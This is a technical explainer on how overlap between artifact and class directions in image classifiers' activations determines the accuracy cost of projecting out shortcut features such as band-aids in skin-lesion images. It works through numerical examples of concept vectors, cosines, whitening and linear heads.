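# How the overlap between artifact directions and class directions affects the accuracy cost of projection

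## Removing an artifact by projecting activations

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign photographs to classes. If a feature irrelevant to the task happens to accompany one class in those examples, the classifier can come to depend on it. Such a feature is called an artifact, and depending on it is called shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language.

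One repair that takes little compute is to find the direction in a trained classifier's activations that represents the artifact, then remove the activations' component along it. Evidence about the class may lie partly along the same direction. Projection then removes some of that evidence too, and accuracy can fall even on photographs that never contained the artifact. The size of the drop depends at least in part on how much the artifact and class directions overlap.

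The standard example comes from photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Many of them show a colourful patch stuck to the skin. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reported patches in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) counted them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and none of 2,506 malignant ones. It identifies the patches as colour calibration charts, though most of the literature on correction calls them band-aids. They carry no information about the lesion, but a network trained on these images without precautions learns to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. The network may then classify a melanoma as benign because there is a patch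 next to it.

### Activations, the head and concept vectors

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The activation, written a, is the vector of numbers that a chosen layer computes for a given input. The part of the network up to that layer turns the input into a, and the rest, called the head, turns a into a score for each class. In many image networks, a layer produces a small grid of numbers for each of several channels, where a channel is roughly a detector for one kind of pattern. Researchers either join all the grids into one long vector or keep only each channel's average or maximum over the image.

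If the layer produces m numbers, every photograph becomes a point in an m-dimensional space, and a concept such as "stripes" may correspond to a direction in that space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) to represent such a direction. An analyst runs images with and without the concept through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. (Later researchers prefer a "pattern-based" CAV, the direction in which activations change with the concept label, to this "filter-based" one.) Kim and colleagues used CAVs for diagnosis, measuring how the score for "zebra" changes when the activation moves slightly along the stripes vector.

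They also noted that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give CAVs that are far from perpendicular. This does no harm in diagnosis, and they used it to make finer comparisons between concepts. But it is a problem for deleting concepts, which others later used CAVs to do.

### The projection

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, turned the diagnostic tool into a repair. Their paper, which appeared in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2022, describes a family of methods under the name class artifact compensation, or ClArC. One member, augmentative ClArC, adds the artifact to training samples from all classes and continues training until the artifact no longer helps to tell them apart. The other, projective ClArC or P-ClArC, needs no further training of the network. It inserts one extra step between the chosen layer and the head:

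h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

The incoming activation is a, and h(a) is the corrected activation passed to the head. The artifact vector v is the artifact's CAV, scaled to length 1. The reference point z is the mean activation of samples without the artifact, usually taken from the class where the artifact occurs. The superscript T denotes the transpose, so vᵀ(a − z) is the dot product of v and a − z.

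In the formula, a − z is the displacement of the activation from the reference point. Its dot product with v is a single number, the component of that displacement along the artifact vector. Multiplying this number by v gives that component as a vector, which is then subtracted from the activation. Afterwards every activation has the same component along v as z does, and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged, so all activations lie on one flat surface through z.

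Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first rises when a band-aid is in the picture, and the second rises with the irregularity of the lesion. Clean benign images average (1, 1), clean malignant images average (1, 5), and a band-aid adds 6 to the first activation. The head has learned to treat a band-aid as evidence that the lesion is benign. It subtracts the first activation and 2 from the second, and classifies the lesion as malignant if the result is positive. The clean averages score 1 − 1 − 2 = −2 and 5 − 1 − 2 = +2, so the head classifies both correctly. With a band-aid, the average malignant image moves to (7, 5) and scores 5 − 7 − 2 = −4, so the head misclassifies it as benign.

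With v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 1), the misread image has a − z = (6, 4), whose component along v is 6. Subtracting 6 × (1, 0) from (7, 5) gives (1, 5), which the head scores at +2. The clean malignant average is also (1, 5). Its component along v, measured from z, is zero, so the projection doesn't change it.

When the head is linear, as in this example, editing its weights can give the same result. The weight vector changes from w = (−1, 1) to w − v(vᵀw) = (0, 1), and the constant changes from −2 to −3. The head's output now depends only on whether the second number is above or below 3, which is halfway between the classes.

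Anders and colleagues say that P-ClArC suppresses the artifact but does not unlearn it. The network's weights do not change, so a head that neglected a good feature in favour of the band-aid still neglects it. The method's advantage is that it needs only a yes/no label for the artifact on a modest set of samples, one vector and one mean. But it treats every input the same way, with or without a band-aid. Later variants correct only the samples that a detector flags.

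### Several artifacts at once

Photographs of skin contain more than band-aids, and a developer may want to remove several artifacts together. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, give the general form. Put the artifact vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and let z be the mean activation of samples that contain none of the artifacts. Then

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

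They derive this by finding the point p closest to a that satisfies Vᵀ(p − z) = 0, meaning that p has the same component as z along every artifact vector. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the correction p − a must be a combination of the columns of V, and substituting this into the constraint fixes the coefficients. With a single unit-length column, VᵀV equals 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. P-ClArC therefore moves each activation the smallest distance in activation space that makes its artifact components equal to those of z, but a short move can still carry an activation across a decision boundary.

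The middle term (VᵀV)⁻¹ corrects for artifact vectors that overlap one another. Without it, the formula would subtract their shared part more than once. The term exists only if no artifact vector is a combination of the others. Each additional independent vector removes another dimension. In the two-number layer above, a second independent artifact vector would send every image, benign or malignant, to z. Real layers have far more dimensions, but still a finite number, so removing more artifacts leaves fewer dimensions for separating the classes.

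### The two assumptions

Bareeva and colleagues state two assumptions behind the method. The shift assumption is that adding the artifact to an image raises the activation along v. The perpendicularity assumption is that the network encodes all other concepts in directions perpendicular to v. They conclude from this that samples without the artifact do not vary along v.

If the shift assumption fails, the projection removes the wrong thing and the shortcut remains. Avoiding this mostly depends on estimating v well. The perpendicularity assumption is more contentious. If it holds, every clean activation has the same component along v as z does, so vᵀ(a − z) is zero and the projection leaves clean activations unchanged. Anders and colleagues, who introduced it, called it "a strong assumption". It is still unclear how badly the assumption fails in trained networks and how much accuracy is lost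 as a result.

There are ordinary reasons to expect artifact directions to overlap with class directions. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that a network's representation of the colours that mark a suspicious lesion may be entangled with its representation of natural skin tone. Bareeva and colleagues describe a horse detector that learned to associate hurdles with horses. Hurdles are striped, so deleting the hurdle direction may also weaken the evidence that separates zebras from horses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that small datasets make it less plausible that the directions are separate. They also note that a feature can be an artifact for one class and legitimate evidence for another, and that P-ClArC applies the same projection to both, a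 problem that improving v would not solve.

Suppose that the band-aid in the two-number example instead pushes activations along v = (0.8, −0.6), so that it also makes the network represent a lesion as more regular. The developer has estimated v perfectly, and z is still (1, 1). For the clean malignant average at (1, 5), a − z = (0, 4) and the component along v is −2.4. The projection moves it to (2.92, 3.56), where the head computes 3.56 − 2.92 − 2 = −1.36, so the classifier now labels as benign an image that it got right before the correction. A malignant image with a band-aid lands on the same point. The projection has therefore removed the band-aid's effect completely, but both images are misclassified.

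A different reference point would help somewhat. With z = (1, 3), midway between the two clean averages, the malignant average scores +0.32 and the benign average −0.32, so both are just on the correct side. But projection shrinks the gap between the two scores from 4 to 0.64 under either choice of z, because changing z shifts both scores by the same amount.

The perpendicularity assumption is stronger than necessary. Deleting the variation of clean images along v does little harm if that variation is unrelated to their class or if the head gives v little weight. Projection reduces accuracy when it removes variation that separates the classes and that the head uses.

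### Collateral damage and the two test sets

Bareeva and colleagues call it collateral damage when a correction suppresses legitimate evidence about the class along with the artifact. This damage usually lowers accuracy on artifact-free samples. Detecting it takes some care in choosing test images.

An ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same collection as the training images, is unsuitable for judging the correction. Band-aids accompany benign lesions in it just as they did in training, so relying on them still produces correct answers. Anders and colleagues point out that a successful correction should therefore *lower* accuracy on such a set, and that it is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether the correction succeeded or merely confused the network.

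Two test sets resolve the ambiguity. The clean test set contains no artifact, and the poisoned test set contains samples of any class into which the experimenter has inserted the artifact. Both are needed. On clean images alone, leaving the classifier unchanged would often score best, since a shortcut does little harm when nothing triggers it. A correction that does well on poisoned images could still ruin the classifier for patients without a band-aid, who are the majority. A correction therefore has to raise poisoned accuracy, and the drop in clean accuracy measures the harm it does.

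Pasting artifacts into images to make a poisoned set can hide the lesion. Nauta and colleagues cut patches out of photographs of benign lesions and pasted them into photographs of malignant ones, then discarded the images where a patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492. Without that step, a wrong answer might reflect a hidden lesion rather than a shortcut.

Some artifacts have no fixed shape to paste into an image. For these, Anders and colleagues poison the activations directly by adding a multiple of v at the chosen layer. This is convenient but, as they recognise, partly circular. The projection removes exactly what they added, so h(a + cv) = h(a) for any number c and any unit vector v, even one that has nothing to do with band-aids. They therefore also use heatmaps of the image regions that matter to the CAV to check whether v responds to the intended object.

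Most of the evidence on how P-ClArC behaves comes from three image collections. ISIC2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, and Bareeva and colleagues work with three artifacts that occur in it naturally (band-aids, skin markers and bright reflections). FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a synthetic collection of 50 invented bird species assembled from five kinds of parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail). Because software renders each scene, an experimenter can produce the same bird with and without a given background object. CelebA contains photographs of celebrity faces with labels such as "smiling". Delzer and Bender stamp a watermark on every picture and, in most cases, make it bolder on the smiling ones.

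## What counts as a class direction and how overlap is measured

In the last worked example, a band-aid pushed activations along v = (0.8, −0.6), and deleting that direction made the classifier miss a melanoma it had previously caught. The clean class means were (1, 1) for benign and (1, 5) for malignant, so the class direction is d = (1, 5) − (1, 1) = (0, 4). The overlap is the cosine of the angle between v and d:

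cos(v, d) = vᵀd / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dot product is 0.8 × 0 − 0.6 × 4 = −2.4 and the lengths are 1 and 4, so the overlap is −0.6. In the earlier version of the example, with v = (1, 0), the overlap was 0.

Researchers have put several different vectors in the place of d, and the results can differ widely for the same network.

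| Vector compared with v | What a developer can learn from the cosine |
|---|---|
| Difference between two class means | Whether the artifact vector lies along the line that separates the two classes |
| Raw mean activation of one class | Whether typical activations of that class point along the artifact vector |
| Head's weights or gradient | Whether the class score responds to movement along the artifact vector |
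| CAVs of other concepts | Which other concepts a projection would disturb |

### Class means, head weights and other concepts

The difference between class means is the most direct choice for predicting collateral damage, provided that the samples are free of the artifact. Suppose half of the benign training images contain a band-aid that adds (6, 0) to the activation. The benign mean is then (4, 1), and the difference between the class means is (−3, 4), which has a cosine of −0.6 with the band-aid direction v = (1, 0). This overlap appears only because the band-aids shifted the benign mean, and the directions for the band-aid and the lesion's irregularity are still perpendicular in this layer.

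With more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own difference in means. Comparing v only with each class mean minus the overall mean can miss a dangerous overlap. Suppose a layer's first activation responds to four-legged animals and its second to stripes. With the overall mean subtracted, zebras average (10, 1), horses (10, 0) and birds (−20, −1). If v = (0, 1), its cosines with these three vectors are 0.10, 0 and −0.05. But the difference between zebras and horses is (0, 1), which equals v, so projecting out v would erase the whole difference between their averages. Bareeva and colleagues built a similar situation into one of their FunnyBirds sets, where four of the ten species differ only in the beak.

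Comparing a direction with the head instead shows how the class score changes along that direction. The comparison uses w if the head is linear and the gradient if it is nonlinear. The gradient lists how fast the class score changes with each activation, and it varies from image to image. Kim and colleagues measure how the zebra score responds to stripes by taking the dot product of this gradient with the CAV for stripes.

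A classifier that needs correcting responds to its artifact by definition, so a large cosine between w and v can come entirely from the shortcut that the developer wants to remove. In the first version of the example, w = (−1, 1) has a cosine of −0.71 with v = (1, 0), although v and d have zero overlap. A cosine of zero between w and v is more informative, because projection doesn't change the scores of a linear head that gives v no weight.

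Comparing with class means and comparing with head weights sometimes give the same result. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, late in training, the last layer's weights become proportional to the class means minus the overall mean. But these means are computed from the whole training set, including images with band-aids, so they can differ from the artifact-free d.

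*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) compares CAVs with one another. If the CAVs for "necktie" and "moustache" overlap, deleting one concept weakens the other. That may not reduce accuracy when the network's task is to recognise blond hair, so the cosine between two concepts is weak evidence about accuracy until someone establishes that a class depends on the weakened concept.

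### Subtracting the common mean

Many image networks set negative activations to zero, so no class mean has a negative coordinate. This inflates cosines with raw class means. In the running example, the means (1, 1) and (1, 5) have cosines of 0.71 and 0.20 with v = (1, 0), although the two classes do not differ along v. If every activation were 10 higher, the means would be (11, 11) and (11, 15), and the cosines would be 0.71 and 0.59. The head's scores would stay the same, because the head subtracts one activation from the other.

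Centring solves this by subtracting the overall mean (1, 3) from each class mean. This leaves (0, −2) for benign and (0, 2) for malignant, both with a cosine of 0 with v. Adding 10 to every activation no longer changes the cosines, since the overall mean also rises by 10. The difference d needs no centring because subtracting one class mean from the other already cancels what they share.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows how badly an uncentred cosine can fail. It tested how well various similarity measures matched neurons to concepts, using a network trained on bird photographs whose neurons stood for known concepts. In this test, the cosine compared a neuron's activations across many images with the concept's labels. Adding 1 to all activations cut the cosine's score from 99.07% to 0.93%. The other measures' scores did not change, including that of the Pearson correlation, which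 is identical to the cosine after centring.

Bareeva and colleagues describe their class vectors as the "mean feature direction of each class" but do not say whether they centred them. Their cosines between ten artifacts and ten FunnyBirds classes range from −0.80 to 0.90, and most artifacts have clearly positive cosines with some classes and clearly negative ones with others. A large mean common to all classes would have pushed each artifact's ten cosines towards the same value, so they probably either centred the class means or used a layer where the common mean was small.

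### How large a cosine arises by chance

Even unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly zero. If one unit vector is fixed as the first axis of an m-dimensional space and a second is drawn at random, with all directions equally likely, their cosine is the first entry of the second vector. By symmetry, each entry of that vector averages 0, and each squared entry averages 1/m because the m squares add up to 1. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m.

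For m = 512, the number of channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet18 and VGG16, this is 0.044. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the distribution of the angle and found it very close to a normal curve from about five dimensions upwards. About 95% of random cosines in 512 dimensions therefore lie between −0.09 and 0.09. A few larger values should be expected among many pairs. For example, 40 random directions form 780 pairs, and by their law for the smallest angle, the largest cosine among these is about 0.14.

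Deleting a direction at this level of overlap does almost no harm. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that, across 472 pairs of a concept and a language model, deleting the concept's own direction reduced the separation between samples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while deleting random directions reduced it only by the chance level of 1/m.

But the 1/√m rule requires entries that average zero, as *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) makes explicit. Two long vectors with random entries between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75 because of the common-mean problem. The rule also requires directions that spread evenly over the whole space, and in real activations a few directions usually carry much of the variance. If all the variance lay evenly in 20 of the 512 dimensions, the standard deviation for unrelated differences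 would be 1/√20, or about 0.22, and an overlap of 0.3 would be unremarkable.

A baseline from the network itself is safer. A developer can split clean images into two random groups, compute a CAV from the split, take its cosine with d, and repeat this many times. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses CAVs from random images as a benchmark, but to compare layers.

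### Sign, absolute value and the orthogonality score

Reversing v has no effect on the projection, because v appears twice in v vᵀ(a − z) and the two minus signs cancel. Reversing d only swaps the names of the classes. The amount of class separation that projection can remove therefore depends on the absolute value of the overlap. The sign shows which class the shortcut moves activations towards. If v points towards the band-aid and d points from benign to malignant, an overlap of −0.6 means that the band-aid moves activations towards benign lesions.

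Signs also cancel in averages, since cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 average to zero. Erogullari and colleagues avoid this in their orthogonality score:

O = 1 − mean |cos(v, c)|

The mean runs over the CAVs c of all other concepts. The score is 1 if v is perpendicular to every c and 0 if it is parallel to all of them. Averaging O over all concepts gives one score for the whole set of CAVs.

The score is a poor warning about any particular artifact because it can hide a large overlap with one concept. CelebA labels 40 attributes of each face. A CAV with a cosine of 0.9 with one other attribute and 0 with the remaining 38 scores 0.977. Random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035, so they score about 0.965. The first CAV gets the better score even though deleting it would badly damage another concept. Reporting the largest absolute cosine alongside O would reveal this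 overlap.

### Why artifacts and classes overlap

Some overlap comes from visual similarity. In ISIC2019, Bareeva and colleagues found that clean images with pale skin or white patches scored high along their vector for bright reflections. Paleness may be relevant to the diagnosis.

Features that occur together in training also tend to have similar CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues tested this by training networks on three versions of Elements, a dataset of computer-generated coloured and textured shapes. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine between the two CAVs was slightly positive. When red and triangle occurred only together, the cosine came close to that of a concept with itself. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines, so the CAV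 for "red" also stood for "not blue" and "not green". Erogullari and colleagues also found similar CAVs for smiling and high cheekbones, which occur together in images of faces.

In the version where only triangles were red, the red CAV also appeared to influence the score for "striped triangle". Yet the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that it was using colour. They attribute the apparent influence to the overlap between the two CAVs. The head can therefore respond along v because of a legitimate feature that overlaps with v.

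Training labels may make an artifact direction overlap with a class direction. Bareeva and colleagues took two FunnyBirds species, inserted a green box into a third of the training pictures of the first, and relabelled those pictures as the second. In the trained ResNet18, clean pictures of the second species also scored high along the green-box vector. Because the box and the species share a label, training does little to separate them in the network's last layers. If this explanation holds generally, overlap is most likely in the classifiers that need correction.

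Correlated features do not always have overlapping directions. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) cites small models by Elhage and colleagues in which correlated features tended to occupy perpendicular dimensions. But those models were trained to reconstruct every feature from a compressed code, which rewards keeping features separate, whereas a classifier only has to predict the label correctly.

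An artifact can also hide part of the object. The green box sometimes covers the bird's beak, so adding the box puts more "box" and less "beak" in the activation. Bareeva and colleagues average over 1,000 pictures with the box and 1,000 without it to dilute this effect. This works if the box covers different parts in different pictures, but if an artifact usually covers the same part, the effect of hiding that part stays in the average.

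### Overlap created by the estimate

A measured overlap may come from the network or from how the developer estimated v. Suppose the band-aid really adds (6, 0), perpendicular to d = (0, 4). All the example images with a band-aid are benign and average (7, 1). If the developer draws the images without a band-aid equally from both classes, they average (1, 3). The difference is (6, −2), whose cosine with d is −0.32. The estimate includes some of the class direction because the two groups differ in diagnosis as well as in band-aids. Comparing only benign images gives (6, 0) and removes the overlap.

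Nicolson and colleagues found a subtler case in photographs of skin lesions. They computed CAVs for medical features such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", using the images in which the feature was absent as the negative examples for both. Concepts with opposite meanings should have negative cosines, but these two had a cosine of 0.11, while "regular vascular structures" had zero or negative cosines with everything else. The pattern disappeared when they used random images as negatives, and they suspect the shared negative set caused it. When the vectors are differences of means, both subtract the same negative average and so share its sampling error. If the two positive averages and the shared negative average differed only by independent errors of equal size, the cosine would be about 0.5.

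Random error in a single vector instead lowers the measured overlap. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost all of the error is perpendicular to d, so it lengthens v while barely changing vᵀd. An error that is as long as the true artifact vector and perpendicular to it multiplies the cosine by about 0.71. A small measured overlap can therefore result from having too few examples.

Matched images partly solve this problem. Bareeva and colleagues pasted artifacts onto clean pictures, so that the two groups differed only in the artifact, and compared the resulting vectors with vectors from ordinary images sorted by label. They scored each vector by its average cosine with the change in activation that the artifact caused in individual pictures. For band-aids in a ResNet18, the score was 0.41 with matched images and 0.17 with sorted ones. For the green box, the scores were 0.82 and 0.56.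 This measure favours the matched vectors because it uses the same kind of pasted picture. It also cannot reach 1 unless an artifact changes every picture's activation in the same direction. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the error lies in the estimate.

Projection deletes whatever lies along the estimated vector, whether the overlap comes from the network or from the estimate. The source matters for the remedy, because better example images can remove only the overlap that the estimate introduced.

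### Whitening and the choice of geometry

Every cosine so far depends on the units of the activations. Suppose we double the second activation in the running example and halve the weight that the head gives it. The scores before projection stay the same, but v changes from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.8, −1.2), d becomes (0, 8), and the overlap goes from −0.6 to −0.83. In the original units, projection shrank the gap between the clean class scores from 4 to 0.64. In the new units, after v is scaled back to length 1, projection changes the gap from 4 to −2.46, so the average malignant lesion scores as more benign than the average benign one.

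*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that there is no obvious reason for ordinary angles in a language model's internal spaces to be meaningful, because training depends only on the model's predictions, and many linear transformations of those spaces leave the predictions unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that head weights and differences of means transform in different ways. Doubling an activation while keeping the predictions the same doubles its entry in the difference of means v and halves its entry in the head weights w. In the example, wᵀv stays at −1.4, but the cosine between w and v changes from −0.99 to −0.87.

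Whitening replaces the original units with ones taken from the data. As *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) sets out, one subtracts the mean activation and multiplies by a matrix W that satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. The whitened activations have equal variance in all directions and no correlations. The cosine between v and d then becomes

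vᵀΣ⁻¹d / √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v × dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Many matrices W satisfy the condition, but they differ only by a rotation, which preserves all angles (*ConceptBasis*, 2026). The choice of W therefore does not affect the result.

The vectors v = (1, 0) and d = (0, 4) are perpendicular in ordinary geometry. If the two activations each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, their correlation is 0.5. Σ⁻¹ then has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, and the whitened cosine between v and d is −0.5. Conversely, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2) have an ordinary cosine of 0.45 but are perpendicular after whitening.

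If two concepts' directions are perpendicular after whitening, that is weak evidence that a network has learned to separate the concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that whitened random vectors have the same geometry as a trained language model's whitened vectors. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) finds that the whitened vectors of a concept and its parent category are nearly perpendicular, much like those of unrelated concepts.

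Which cosine to use depends on the correction. P-ClArC uses an ordinary dot product to calculate the component it deletes, so the ordinary cosine, in the units of the layer where it projects, measures how much of d it removes. The whitened cosine is relevant to how small the loss could be for a correction that also accounted for correlations between activations.

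## How much class evidence a projection deletes when the head is unchanged

The cosine between v and d describes one layer. How much the class scores change also depends on how the head uses that layer. For a linear head the change can be calculated exactly. Write the score as f(a) = w·a + b, where w·a is the dot product wᵀa and b is a constant. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) describes P-ClArC as a shift along the artifact vector whose size depends on the image. The shift is −v·(a − z), and each unit of movement along v changes the score by w·v, so

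f(h(a)) − f(a) = −(w·v)(v·(a − z))

The factor w·v is a property of the head and is the same for every image, but v·(a − z) varies.

### Artifact effect and class evidence

Suppose a band-aid shifts an activation by a vector p. It then adds w·p to the score of an uncorrected classifier. Take two images that differ only in the band-aid and apply the formula to both. The reference point cancels, and the projection removes this much of the band-aid's effect:

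(w·v)(v·p)

If v points exactly along p, this equals w·p, which is the whole effect. The same subtraction works for the two clean class means, which differ by d. The head separates them by w·d, which we can call the class response, and the projection removes this much of it:

(w·v)(v·d)

Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the class evidence deleted per unit of artifact effect suppressed:

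(v·d) / (v·p)

This ratio doesn't depend on the head. If v is accurate, the numerator is the overlap times the length of d, and the denominator is the length of p. A faint band-aid therefore has a worse ratio than a bold one with the same direction, even though deleting either direction removes the same amount of class evidence. The ratio is more useful for comparing candidate vectors within one network, where p and d are fixed.

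If w·v = 0, the projection changes no scores, however much v overlaps with d, so it doesn't suppress the artifact's effect either. The correction works only if the artifact vector v overlaps with the head w, and it deletes class evidence if v also overlaps with the class direction d. A developer who wants to limit this loss therefore has to look for a small v·d, since a small w·v would leave the shortcut in place.

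With more than two classes, each pair has its own w, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so projecting out v doesn't affect them if w·v is zero for every pair. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) calls the set of such directions the head's invisible subspace. This subspace is usually large. For example, eight classes have at most seven independent score differences, so a linear head on a 512-channel layer has an invisible subspace of at least 505 dimensions.

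Deleting a random direction should therefore do little harm, but Anders and colleagues found that deleting randomly generated vectors greatly reduced accuracy on coloured handwritten digits. Their head was non-linear, which may explain part of the drop. Accuracy would also drop if the vectors' random entries averaged above zero, because such vectors overlap with what all the activations have in common.

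An inaccurate v can harm a head that never used the artifact. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give the example of a classifier that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. Let the first activation carry profession and the second gender, so that d = (1, 0), p = (0, 1) and w = (1, 0). If the developer's estimate of the gender direction is slanted toward profession, with v = (0.6, 0.8), then w·v is 0.6 instead of 0. The weights after projection are (0.64, −0.48), so the head has lost 36% of its response to profession and now responds to gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier trained to detect gender can learn a slanted direction like this even when the gender feature alone would identify gender perfectly.

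### The share of the class response that disappears

Dividing the deleted class evidence by the original class response gives the share lost:

(w·v)(v·d) / (w·d)

Projecting out the artifact direction v deletes a share cos(w, v) cos(v, d) / cos(w, d) of the class evidence, where w is the head's weight vector and d is the class direction. If w is parallel to d, this share is cos²(v, d). The overlap is squared because it determines both how much of d lies along v and how strongly the head responds to v. For other heads, the share can be very different from cos²(v, d).

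This example uses simpler coordinates for the band-aid that also makes a lesion look more regular. The first activation now rises with the lesion's regularity and the second with the band-aid. The mean activations for clean malignant and benign lesions differ by d = (1, 0), the band-aid adds p = (0.6, 0.8), and the head computes a benign score with weights w = (1, 1). The developer has estimated the artifact direction perfectly, so v = p, which gives w·v = 1.4, v·d = 0.6 and w·d = 1.

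The projection removes 1.4 × 1 = 1.4 from the band-aid's effect, which is all of it, and 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 from the class response. The new weights are

(1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

So 84% of the class response disappears, although cos² is only 36%. To see where the rest comes from, split the original weights into a part along d and a part along v:

(1, 1) = 0.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8)

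The part along v supplied 0.75 of the original class response of 1, because regular lesions also score along the band-aid vector. The projection deletes all 0.75. It also deletes 36% of the 0.25 that the part along d supplied, leaving a class response of 0.16.

This head has learned the shortcut so thoroughly that most of its legitimate evidence reaches the score through the band-aid vector. Cos² understates the share lost whenever a shortcut favours the class whose features the artifact resembles. For example, with v = (0.2, 0.98) and w = (1, 4), cos² is 4% but the share lost is 82%.

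The share can also exceed 100%, and then the average benign lesion scores as more malignant than the average malignant one. That happened when we doubled the units of one activation and the gap between the classes went from 4 to −2.46. The share can also be negative. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, −1), the band-aid slightly lowers the head's score for the benign class before projection, and projection strengthens the class response by 12%.

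Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, state the geometric fact behind cos²: deleting v leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of any unit vector that has cosine ρ with it. They add that this describes the internal representation, not the output error. In their experiment, small networks compressed 16 features into four numbers and reconstructed them. Two of the features pointed in opposite directions, so ρ was −1. Deleting the direction of one raised the mean squared error on the other from 0.020 to 0.046, averaged over 30 networks. Suppressing the unwanted feature in the output layer instead left the other's error unchanged.

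### Why lost output is not lost accuracy

A two-class classifier labels an example correctly when its score falls on the correct side of a threshold. If every score and the threshold shrink by the same factor, no decision changes. Accuracy depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread of scores within each class.

Suppose clean images scatter around their class mean with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The standard deviation of the score is then ‖w‖, the length of w, and the signal-to-noise ratio is (w·d)/‖w‖. In the running example, the projection raises this ratio from 1/√2 = 0.71 to 0.16/0.20 = 0.80. This makes the classes easier to tell apart on clean images, even though the projection removes 84% of the class response.

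This happened because the original head gave the second activation a weight of 1, even though on clean images that activation doesn't differ between the classes and only adds noise. The projection deleted much of the signal but an even larger proportion of the noise.

Suppose the class means are four noise units apart, so that d = (4, 0). If the noise is normal and the threshold is midway between the classes, the projection raises accuracy from 92% to 95%. But the head becomes much less confident, because the average benign image's score falls from 2 above the threshold to 0.32 above it, which lowers a logistic output from 88% to 58%. Average class probabilities would therefore make the projection look severely damaging, even though accuracy does not fall.

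Either of two changes to the example would reverse the result. If the head had never learned the shortcut and had w = (1, 0), its signal-to-noise ratio with d = (1, 0) would fall from 1.00 to 0.80. If instead the noise in the two activations had a correlation of −0.5, the original head's equal weights would cancel much of that noise before projection, and the ratio would fall from 1.00 to 0.66. So the share of the class response that projection removes does not even determine whether separation improves or worsens.

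A small class response is still a weakness, because other contributions to the score do not shrink with it. A second, uncorrected artifact that adds 0.5 to the benign score would have little effect when the class means are 2 on either side of the threshold, but it would move the average malignant image to the wrong side when they are 0.32 on either side. The reference point can shift scores in the same way.

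### What the reference point does to the threshold

Projection about a reference point z changes the constant term in a linear head's score from b to b + (w·v)(v·z). Only the component of z along v matters, so choosing a reference point means choosing a single number. Moving z by t along v adds (w·v)t to every score, which shifts both classes relative to the threshold but leaves the gap between them unchanged.

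When z is at the clean benign mean, as it usually is, the projection leaves the average benign score unchanged, so the entire loss in class response comes from the average malignant score. If the threshold was midway between the classes, the average malignant image crosses it when the projection removes more than half the class response. For a head with w parallel to d, this happens when cos² exceeds 1/2, which means an overlap above about 0.71.

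The running example is well past that point. With the class means four noise units apart and z at the benign mean, the average malignant image ends up 1.36 on the benign side of the threshold. The scores now have a standard deviation of 0.2, so practically every clean malignant image is misclassified. With z midway between the class means, the same projection gives both classes the 95% accuracy calculated above. The artifact vector, the head and the amount of class evidence deleted are the same in both cases.

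The table shows the same comparison for a head with w parallel to d, again with normal noise and class means four noise units apart. Without correction, this head classifies 98% of each class correctly. When z is at the benign mean, the malignant mean lies 2(1 − 2c²)/√(1 − c²) standard deviations of the score on the correct side of the threshold, where c is the overlap, and the benign mean lies 2/√(1 − c²) on the correct side. When z is midway between the class means, both lie 2√(1 − c²) on the correct side.

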